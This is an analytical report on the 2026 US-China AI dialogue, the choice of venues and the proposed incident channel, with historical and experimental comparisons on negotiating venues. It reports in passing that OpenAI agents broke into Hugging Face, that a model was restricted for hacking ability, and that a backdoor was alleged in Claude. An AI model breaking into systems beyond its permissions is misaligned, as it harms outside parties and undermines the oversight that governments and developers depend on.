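Graylin's report suggests that Chinese experts can be frank at home, at least in private. Engineers told him repeatedly that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and one called them "less than H100", a reference to an Nvidia chip from 2022. This contradicted their own country's publicity, and they said it during a conference where Huawei was presenting its latest system.

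He learned less about whether the government was pressing laboratories to stop releasing open models, a more sensitive subject. The heads of Chinese laboratories told him they faced no such pressure, but that same month Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have known, that officials may have disagreed among themselves, or that the plan was narrower than it sounded. The executives may also have known and felt unable to tell a foreigner. They might have been more forthcoming in Singapore, though they would still have had to return to China and live under the same government.

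Some Chinese participants see an advantage in meeting outside China, as Xiao Qian's call for safe venues in third countries shows. But the digital economy group met in Beijing and still addressed the most extreme risks. Its members called for leading laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, free from "bilateral pressures". They also proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres. They wanted Britain, Canada and Singapore to join discussions of extreme risks, but did not ask any of them to provide the venue.

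## Government talks of 2026 on American and Chinese soil

When the American and Chinese governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, they held every known meeting in China or the United States, without an outside host or convener.

| Date | Place | Main participants | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Beijing | Trump, Xi | Agreement to hold a government dialogue |
| 20 September | New York, headquarters of JPMorgan Chase | Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer, He Lifeng | First AI session within the trade talks; American proposal for an alert system |
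| 23–25 September | Washington | Trump, Xi | Formal launch of the dialogue; agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |
| 19 November | Shenzhen, beside APEC | Trump, Xi | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent |
| Mid-December (planned) | Miami, beside the G20 | Trump, Xi | None announced in advance |

### Beijing in May

Trump's visit to Beijing was the first by an American president in nine years. The two governments had planned it for early April but postponed it because of the war in Iran, according to the Wikipedia article *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*.

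The presidents' only agreement on AI was to hold talks. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026). The talks started about eighteen weeks later.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with making the two countries' approach to AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, was more cautious and referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Bessent gave Chinese critics a reason for caution when he said, as quoted by Lawder, that the Americans would put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those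 out to the world". Cai Cuihong had objected to such an arrangement the same week.

### A bank's headquarters in New York

By late July the two governments had settled on September for the talks and on Bessent to lead the American side, but had not chosen a location, according to Reuters' sources. Evidently neither thought it had to choose the location first. Chinese officials were still deciding which ministries to send.

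Analysts told Reuters that Beijing wanted to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. Beijing also wanted to know how Washington would control the release of later models and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight ones. One source said China hoped for technical rather than political talks. Chinese officials said little in public. When a reporter asked on 7 September whether talks were imminent, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

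The session finally took place on Sunday 20 September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one with Greer, the US trade representative. Neither government seems to have explained why they met at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase, America's largest bank. The venue was hardly neutral, but New York was convenient, since Xi was due in Washington three days later and other leaders were arriving for the UN General Assembly. The bank is not known to have taken part in the talks.

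Bessent told reporters afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the trade talks and said in only one sentence that the teams had also discussed AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

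The negotiators do not seem to have discussed much detail. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that time had been very short and that the two countries would take up specific questions in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

### The Washington summit

Xi's state visit was his first trip to Washington in more than a decade. On 26 September both governments published lists of results. In nearly identical passages on AI, they announced a dialogue about its "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight.

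The governments gave the dialogue different names, however. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentioned no agreement on terms. The different names matter little here, because both governments clearly meant the same forum. But they still have to define an "incident" together, and their different accounts of the agreement on terms suggest that this may be difficult.

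The two governments disagreed more seriously about how the dialogue fits into the wider governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Two days after the lists came out, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, another Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, whether China had moved towards the American model by accepting a bilateral format (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Each government could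 therefore join the dialogue without giving up its position on the UN.

Some reporters compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The memorandum may prove as useful as the incident channel in an AI emergency, since an officer who sees a cyberattack or a stray drone may not know at first whether AI caused it.

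### Shenzhen and the military understanding

In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent set out what the Americans wanted from the next meeting. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, and warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

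Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen nine days later, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. They also had trade, Iran and Taiwan to discuss. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting with little visible progress on technology.

The announcement about military AI came from Bessent alone, in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne reported that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first statement is broader and would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second might allow that drone to operate on its own, as long as a person had ordered the campaign.

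The Chinese readout does not make clear which he meant. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The readout presented this as Xi's own view rather than a joint decision, and did not mention weapons or military operations. It listed one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

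In Lima in 2024, both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, but the public evidence for it is weaker because it rests on Bessent's account alone. Xi's statement is compatible with that account, and Chinese officials do not appear to have contradicted it, but Chinese military officers have no public text in which to check what their government agreed to.

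### Did the November talks happen?

The governments had promised another exchange on AI, "in November" according to the Chinese list and "by November" according to the White House. On 17 November, the day before the APEC summit opened, they had still not announced a separate date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of early December, there is no public sign that a separate round took place in either country or elsewhere.

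The governments may count the Shenzhen summit as the November exchange. Yonhap had read the White House text that way in September, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue. Officials could also have met quietly alongside it. But if the presidents' meeting was the only exchange, it is hard to see how the two leaders could have covered the subjects the Chinese side had in mind.

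A commentary by the account Yuyuan Tantian listed three steps. The United States and China would first agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to report. Finally, they would connect their talks to a wider discussion in which more countries had a voice. The commentary is not an official agenda, but the account is close enough to the government to be a fair guide to Chinese thinking. The commentary's call for consequences for failing to report is stricter than anything American officials have said publicly about the channel.

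The presidents next plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced a separate AI session there. Stan reported that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any AI result in Miami would therefore probably have to come from the two presidents rather than the full summit.

### Why they managed without a host

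The presidents had reasons other than AI to visit each other. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025) shows that in November 2025 Bessent was already talking about as many as four meetings, mainly to protect the trade truce. This was months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview or OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials therefore added AI to visits the leaders already wanted, and did not need a neutral host to bring them together.

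Both leaders also wanted the visits to go well. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* argues that Beijing hoped to extend the truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Trump wanted China to buy American farm goods, particularly with congressional elections due in November. An AI dialogue was fairly easy to announce, since neither government had to change its policy. There is some evidence that the desire for successful visits also restrained the Americans. In July, Reuters reported that Washington had held off putting DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions.

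Alarm about Mythos better explains why AI was on the agenda at all. A model that can break into other people's computers is a much more concrete problem than the runaway AI that Chinese officials had dismissed in Geneva. Reuters linked Mythos to the restrictions on model exports that Chinese authorities were considering in July. Mythos also helps explain why a treasury secretary was leading talks about AI. Lawder reported that Bessent's department had been working with the eleven largest American banks to fix weaknesses that such a model might find.

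The Hugging Face break-in in July, an accident at an American laboratory, may well explain why the talks turned to incidents, though it came too late to explain the agreement in May to hold them. In May Bessent spoke about keeping models from criminals and terrorists, while in September he proposed a system for governments to warn each other. Xiao draws a hopeful lesson from the break-in, because an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) reportedly helped to contain the American agents.

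The two alarmed governments met in New York rather than somewhere like Singapore because they were using the trade channel, which already had senior negotiators and a meeting date, so no convener had to persuade anyone to attend. He Lifeng also far outranked Yang Tao, the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Because trade negotiators routinely discuss export controls, the Chinese side could raise them in New York without derailing the discussion of safety, although neither government has said whether this happened.

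Neutral cities may have helped indirectly, because the trade negotiators had met mostly in third countries in 2025. By the time they took up AI, they knew each other well enough to no longer need a neutral city.

The trade channel has disadvantages too. AI got only part of one crowded meeting. Greer was also among the officials considering trade measures over how China develops AI, so a Chinese negotiator who described a weakness in a Chinese model would have been telling someone who might use that information. If the trade truce collapses in January, the AI talks could easily stop too.

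Each side has suggested that the other agreed to talk out of weakness. Bessent credited the American lead for the talks, while Chinese commentators claimed that Washington wanted them because it feared losing that lead, according to Asia Times. Both explanations were suited to domestic audiences, and neither can be checked. The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the visits and the trade channel made a neutral host unnecessary, while Mythos gave the negotiators something urgent to discuss.

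### Suspicion on both sides

The talks went ahead despite several new disputes. On 8 September, twelve days before the New York meeting, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. Lim and Kok reported that China called the accusation "groundless". In July, Bessent had complained of finding "watermarks" from American models in many Chinese ones.

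Chinese institutions distrusted American products as well. Xiao writes that a Chinese national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. She also lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, and worries that each measure will provoke another.

Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. That day, a reporter asked Mao Ning whether a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the summit. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised 'closed and exclusive small circles', but she did not threaten to cancel anything and said the two sides were still in communication about the leaders' meeting, according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

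Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The warm welcome did not change what American officials said about Chinese AI. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A suspicious reader in Beijing would have seen a case for holding China back alongside the agreement to cooperate.

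Chinese complaints about the agenda also continued. In a November speech, Bessent publicly listed the American side's subjects, including model testing, while the Chinese government's summary of the dialogue listed none. This was partly Beijing's own choice, as Xiao had pointed out in August. Yuyuan Tantian partly made up for the omission with its own list, and insisted that China should take a full part in the discussion.

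### Taking turns instead of meeting on neutral ground

Alternating visits gave the presidents much of the equal standing that a neutral host is meant to provide. If they meet in Miami, each country will have hosted two of their four meetings in 2026. The two sides also carefully matched their gestures. Each capital held a state visit, and Xi went to the airport, returning a similar welcome from Trump in Washington.

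The wording of their joint slogan also became a little more equal. In May the White House said in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the relationship should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The change was small, but Chinese diplomats often complain of a lack of respect. Hosting did not give either government control over the other's text. In Washington, the Americans could not get "super intelligence" into the Chinese list. In Shenzhen, the Chinese government used the term in its readout only when reporting what Trump had said.

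Taking turns as host is more fragile than meeting on neutral ground, though. In Geneva, neither side needs a return visit to be treated as an equal. When the two sides alternate, the guest accepts a temporary disadvantage because it expects the host to visit next. If a war or a trade dispute cancels that visit, the exchange ends unevenly. The delay of Trump's trip to Beijing in April shows how easily this could happen.

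Taking turns as host has also worked better for presidents than for their officials. The only publicly known working session on AI took place in New York, and no Chinese-hosted session has been announced. Taking turns is even harder for experts because they need visas and permission to travel.

Taking turns as host does not give both sides an equal part in writing the agenda, and a neutral venue would not have done so either. Xi could host Trump in Shenzhen while American officials proposed most of the AI items.

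Vietnam is due to host APEC in 2027 and Britain the G20, so unless the presidents arrange special visits, their next opportunities to meet after Miami will again be in third countries.

### What third parties could still do

The presidents have not supplied the rules that the incident channel needs. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. One government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have already discussed risk tiers, and Singapore's prime minister has proposed an international trial of incident reporting. A neutral convener could ask both sides to classify the same twenty hypothetical incidents, then show the negotiators where their answers differed.

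Companies are missing from the official talks, as Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok. Their engineers will usually be the first to notice that a model has escaped or attacked someone, so news could be slow to reach a channel between two ministries. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities know the most about frontier models but governments make the decisions. She suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and a technical working group that meets regularly. Singapore's conference already attracts researchers from companies in both countries, and its organizers could help choose the group's members.

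Yuyuan Tantian mentions many third-party organisations already travelling between the two countries as intermediaries, but does not name them. It also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could try out cooperation with China while the federal government moved more slowly. The idea has some basis, since California is home to most of the leading American laboratories, but a state cannot speak for the Pentagon or lift federal chip controls.

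No outside party can make the two governments use the channel once it exists. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Mediators can help the two sides agree on the form of an alert and rehearse sending one, but Chinese and American leaders will have to give the officials on duty permission to answer.

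## Venue effects in trade talks, older diplomacy and experiments

The trade negotiators who took up AI in New York in September 2026 had spent most of the previous year meeting in third countries. Those meetings covered tariffs, rare earths and TikTok rather than AI risk, but they are a useful comparison because each delegation kept the same leaders from city to city.

### Five cities in six months

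Scott Bessent, Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng held five rounds of trade talks between May and October 2025. Most of the results in the table come from CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster.

| Round | Reason for the place | Pressure at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May | Bessent was already going to Switzerland for talks with the Swiss | Tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods and 125% on American ones | Tariffs cut to 30% and 10%, partly through a 90-day suspension; regular consultations set up |
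| London, June | He was visiting at the British government's invitation | Disputes over rare earths and technology exports; the presidents had just spoken by telephone | Framework for carrying out the Geneva terms |
| Stockholm, July | Both sides asked Sweden to host | Truce due to expire on 12 August | No deal at the table; a 90-day extension two weeks later |
| Madrid, September | Bessent was in Europe before Trump's state visit to Britain | American deadline for the sale of TikTok, days away | Basic framework on TikTok |
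| Kuala Lumpur, October | Trump was about to arrive for a regional summit | New Chinese export controls; Trump's threat of a further 100% tariff; a Trump–Xi meeting days later | An American tariff dropped; each side's newest export controls suspended for a year |

CGTN credits the Stockholm round with extending the truce. But Li (2025), in *What next for US, China after talks end with no trade deal?*, reported the day after the round that the two sides had agreed only to keep working towards an extension.

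Most of the reasons for the choice of city concern the participants' travel plans. Sweden is the main exception. The Swedish government said it arranged the meeting at the parties' joint request (Government Offices of Sweden's *Sweden hosts trade dialogue between United States and People's Republic of China* (2025)). Niklas Swanström, who runs a Stockholm security institute, pointed to Sweden's history as a neutral mediator and to a new Chinese ambassador with a milder tone than his predecessor (ISDP's *Niklas Swanström in the South China Morning Post* (2025)). But Sweden had joined NATO the year before, and Britain and Spain were also members. When AmCham China, the American business chamber in Beijing, called Europe "the neutral stage" for these talks, it can only have meant that the cities were neither American nor Chinese.

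Switzerland has the best claim to have done more than provide a venue. The Diplomat's *Thank Switzerland for the China-US Tariff Truce* (2025) argues that most analysts overlooked its "quiet mediation". The Swiss government's *International trade* (2025) confirms that the country's president and vice-president met He Lifeng and then the Americans the day before the talks. The negotiators used the Swiss UN ambassador's residence, an 18th-century manor by the lake, and Swissinfo reported that Greer praised the atmosphere. But Swissinfo also reported that the Swiss government declined to comment on the substance because it was not directly involved, so "good offices" describes Switzerland's role better than "mediation". Hosting also earned Switzerland little goodwill. In August Trump put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, more than the 30% he had left on Chinese goods in May.

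### Venue or pressure?

The results matched the economic pressure on both governments more closely than the neutrality of the venue. Geneva had the most neutral of the European hosts and produced the largest tariff cut, but tariffs above 100% were choking off trade and both governments badly needed a way out. The truce was in trouble within weeks. Newsday lists disputes over an American plan to revoke Chinese students' visas and a reported pause in exports of jet engine and semiconductor technology. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, said that such disputes had wasted 30 of the truce's 90 days (Fortune (2025)). Trump and Xi restarted the process by telephone, and their negotiators then repaired the Geneva terms in London, the capital of a close American ally.

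Stockholm was at least as neutral as London, but the negotiators had two weeks left before their deadline and left without a deal. By the time they met in Kuala Lumpur, both sides had made new threats and their presidents were due to meet four days later. The negotiators settled much more there.

None of this shows what would have happened in Beijing or Washington, because all five rounds took place in third countries. Trump's first term offers a rough comparison, since negotiators mostly alternated between the two capitals in 2018 and 2019. The talks broke down in May 2019, resumed, and led to an agreement that Trump and a Chinese vice-premier signed at the White House in January 2020. Trade talks held in the two capitals could therefore fail and recover much as they later did in Europe.

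The negotiators planned a sixth round for Paris in March 2026. They held the eighth in New York in September to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called the New York exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", according to China Daily's *Beijing, Washington hold candid exchanges during talks on economic and trade issues* (2026). CGTN had used the same three adjectives for the rounds in third countries.

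### Ambassadors in Geneva and Warsaw

The United States and the People's Republic of China had no diplomatic relations when their ambassadors began meeting in Geneva on 1 August 1955. U. Alexis Johnson, the ambassador to Czechoslovakia, represented the United States, and Wang Bingnan, the ambassador to Poland, represented China. Within six weeks they agreed that each country would let the other's civilians go home. This was the only formal agreement the talks produced in 136 meetings over fifteen years, mainly because neither government would give way on Taiwan.

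The talks lapsed at the end of 1957, when Washington tried to replace Johnson with a lower-ranking diplomat. They resumed in Warsaw in September 1958, while Chinese artillery was shelling islands held by Taiwan and the United States was preparing to defend them. Warsaw suited Wang, who was posted there. Although it was the capital of a Soviet ally, the Americans accepted it because having a channel during the crisis mattered more to them than having a neutral host.

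The Polish government provided a small palace for the talks, and American diplomats assumed that it had bugged the building. This bothered the Chinese more after China and the Soviet Union became enemies. The last two meetings, in early 1970, took place in the Chinese and American embassies in Warsaw. The breakthrough came the next year, when Pakistan carried messages between the two governments and Henry Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing.

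When Washington and Beijing did not recognise each other, meeting in Geneva and Warsaw let them talk without either receiving the other's envoy at home. They now recognise each other, so a third country has less to offer them.

### Helsinki and Vienna

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) are a closer parallel to talks on AI risk, because the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to limit weapons that endangered both. Their delegations opened the talks in Helsinki in November 1969 and then alternated between there and Vienna. Austria was neutral by law. Finland stayed out of alliances but had a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, which the Americans tolerated.

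The two hosts gave the delegations a settled routine for two and a half years of technical work. The Americans found that Soviet civilians in the room knew little about their own country's missiles, and a Soviet general once asked an American delegate not to discuss such details in front of them. An exchange of this kind is valuable when one side's experts and diplomats don't share information, as may well be true of AI.

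But the hosts could not give the delegations authority. When the talks stalled over whether to limit offensive missiles as well as defences against them, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, settled the question privately in Washington in May 1971. They did not tell the American delegation until the end. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements in Moscow a year later. The two governments did the routine work on neutral ground but made the main bargains on home ground, much as the American and Chinese presidents later handled AI.

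Leaders themselves sometimes need a neutral place to meet. In *Summit Meetings*, Druckman and Wallensteen (2017) studied 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. They explain that accepting an invitation can look like bowing to the other side, so leaders often meet somewhere like Geneva, Vienna or Reykjavik. They found statistically that conflicts prompted the summits but were not better managed because of them. They did not compare neutral sites with home ground, so the finding is a caution about summits in general.

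A host can also lose its neutrality. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin met in Geneva in June 2021, partly because the city has summit facilities, according to Swissinfo's *Biden-Putin summit*. Eight months later, Russia invaded Ukraine. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions, and Moscow has since refused to treat it as impartial.

### Trump and Kim in Singapore

Singapore was a practical place for Trump and Kim Jong Un to meet in June 2018. The United States and North Korea both had embassies there, and Kim could reach it, although he had to borrow a Chinese airliner. Singapore's government spent about S$16 million, much of it on security, and paid the North Korean delegation's hotel bill. A host can also share the cost. Swissinfo's *Why does Switzerland host peace talks?* reports that when American and Iranian officials met at a Swiss resort in June 2026, Switzerland paid for security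 and Qatar, whose sovereign wealth fund owns the resort, covered costs at the venue.

Trump and Kim signed a one-page statement in which Kim promised to "work toward" the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula. The statement did not define denuclearisation, set a timetable or provide for inspections. They met again in February 2019 in Vietnam, another Asian country on good terms with both. The Hanoi summit ended early because they could not agree on how many sanctions the United States would lift in return for the closure of one nuclear complex. Their officials met in Stockholm in October, but those talks broke down in a day.

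Singapore made it easier for leaders who could hardly have visited each other's capitals to hold a first meeting, but the choice of host could not settle their disagreement over what they had promised. Talks held by two later hosts with similar advantages produced no agreement.

### Pugwash was less neutral than its reputation

Organisers of scientists' dialogues on AI often look back to the Pugwash conferences. The first met in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, and brought together 22 scientists from ten countries, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan. The organisers had first planned to meet in non-aligned India, but the Suez crisis disrupted this. They met instead in Canada, a founding member of NATO, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered his house and money.

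Later conferences moved between the blocs and neutral countries, with sessions in Austria, Moscow and Vermont. This model was closer to the rotating, jointly run dialogues that Chinese and Western AI scientists hold today than to a permanent neutral site. Soviet scientists kept attending through several crises, but Chinese scientists stopped after the 1960 Moscow conference, as relations between Beijing and Moscow soured, and did not return until 1985.

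Pugwash had some influence, although historians disagree about how much. In 1962 American and Soviet participants suggested using sealed, automatic seismic stations to check a nuclear test ban without many foreign inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that winter. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the treaty they negotiated in Moscow and signed in 1963 allowed underground testing and needed no stations.

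### Home advantage in the laboratory

Past negotiations differed in more than their venues. *Location in negotiation* (Brown and Baer, 2011) came much closer to varying only the venue, in three experiments where pairs of students bargained over a price.

In one experiment, some students became "residents" of an office. They had twenty minutes to put their name outside, choose a chair and posters, write their schedule on a board and check their email, and they kept the key. Their opponents waited elsewhere and were told they would be negotiating in the other person's office. Each pair then bargained over the price of coffee, in what the consultancy Influence at Work describes as an annual supply contract. Residents got a better price whether they were buying or selling.

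Baer said that people on home ground could expect to claim between 60% and 160% more value than visitors, according to WashU's *Playing hardball in negotiations*. If the two sides had $100 of gains to divide, the home side would get about $62 at the low end and $72 at the high end. These effects are very large given that the home ground was only a borrowed office with a few posters, and the results would need to be repeated with experienced negotiators before one could rely on the exact figures.

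To create a neutral condition, Brown and Baer told some students that their opponent had only arrived at the office earlier and had no lasting claim to it. These students did better than visitors but worse than residents, so being at home helped and being a guest hurt. The room was neutral because of what the students believed about who owned it, which suggests that a hotel in a third country could still feel like one side's territory if that side had chosen and arranged it.

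In another experiment, Brown and Baer measured confidence before the bargaining and found that it explained part of the gap. They then gave some visitors a fake assessment that rated them as skilled negotiators, which raised their confidence and helped eliminate the home advantage. A government that worries about sending its officials abroad may therefore gain more from preparing them well than from insisting on a neutral venue such as Geneva.

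### Biased and neutral mediators

Research on peace talks has focused more on the mediator than on the venue. Ari (2022) introduced a dataset that records the exact location of talks between governments and armed groups from 1975 to 2013, and described the systematic study of peace talks as underdeveloped. More studies have examined the effect of a mediator's neutrality, and their results do not clearly favour neutral mediators.

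Kydd (2003) argued that a biased mediator is sometimes easier to believe. Suppose a mediator warns one side that its enemy will fight rather than give in. A mediator who only wants peace would say this whether or not it was true, since the warning might produce a concession. A mediator who favours the enemy has even more reason to say it. But a mediator who favours the side being warned would rather that side held out, and so would give the warning only if it were true.

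Kydd's examples are Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state who failed to avert the Falklands War in 1982, and Viktor Chernomyrdin, the Russian envoy who helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999. Haig admitted he sympathised with Britain, so Argentina had reason to doubt his warnings that the British would fight. Russia was sympathetic to Serbia, so Slobodan Milošević could believe Chernomyrdin when he said NATO would not back down.

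Influence can matter as much as credibility. At Camp David in 1978, Jimmy Carter was closer to Israel than to Egypt, but Egypt wanted him there because only the United States could get Israel to change its position. He could also offer both countries aid. Druckman and Wallensteen note that direct meetings made the Egyptian and Israeli leaders dislike each other more, so Carter dealt with them separately.

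Isak Svensson, a Swedish political scientist, found that settlements with power sharing, international guarantees or amnesties commonly came from talks with at least one biased mediator. A criticism published in E-International Relations is that studies favouring such mediators tend to judge success almost entirely by the deals reached. This is a fair criticism, since a powerful mediator can push through an agreement that neither side intends to keep.

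Bias may also matter less than either camp suggests. In the *Biased Mediation* model, the parties refuse a mediator who is too biased, but a biased mediator they do accept can be as effective as a neutral one. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* discusses the argument that the difference between a mediator's ties to the two sides is what matters, rather than its ties to one of them. On that view, Singapore's military links with Washington would be less of a problem if it had comparably strong links with Beijing.

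No third country has Carter's kind of influence over the United States and China, and Switzerland cannot offer either of them enough to make it accept inspections. Kydd's argument about credibility is easier to apply. Beijing might not believe a Swiss official who said American safety proposals were sincere, because Switzerland wants its meetings to succeed. A Chinese scientist who had studied the same proposals and had no wish to see China held back would be more convincing. This example applies a model about threats of war to a question about motives, so it is only suggestive. In a later model, Kydd found that mediators need to be fairly even-handed when the problem is mistrust rather than doubt about who will fight, and Chinese suspicion of containment is mostly mistrust.

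### From a price to a shared danger

The coffee experiments measured how two people divided a fixed amount, so the resident could gain only at the visitor's expense. In much of a negotiation about AI risk, the two sides can gain or lose together. If they design a bad incident channel, both governments are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack, so the host gains nothing from having confused its guest.

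Other parts of the negotiation do resemble bargaining over a price. The two sides might have to decide whose tests become the standard, who discloses an incident first or whose laboratories admit inspectors. Chinese critics fear American control most on these subjects, and if location affects AI talks at all, it should matter most for them.

Even on those subjects, the effect is probably much smaller than in the laboratory. The students bargained alone and could accept any price they liked. Diplomats follow instructions and consult colleagues and their capital, and meeting in Washington would not lead a Chinese delegation to accept American inspectors. Governments also meet repeatedly, so they can take turns hosting. *Home or Away?* (Berridge 2011), a study of whether states should negotiate in their own capitals or through their embassies abroad, finds home advantage "less clear" in diplomacy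 than in sport. Some states are as keen to negotiate abroad as others are to do so at home.

A visitor may also learn things that would be harder to discover on neutral ground. *Negotiation Logistics*, advice from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, notes that neutral sites can reduce pressure, especially in disputes, but give each party less chance to see how the other works. This matters little in a price negotiation, but more when two governments each need to know how carefully the other tests its models and who in its system would answer the phone after an accident.
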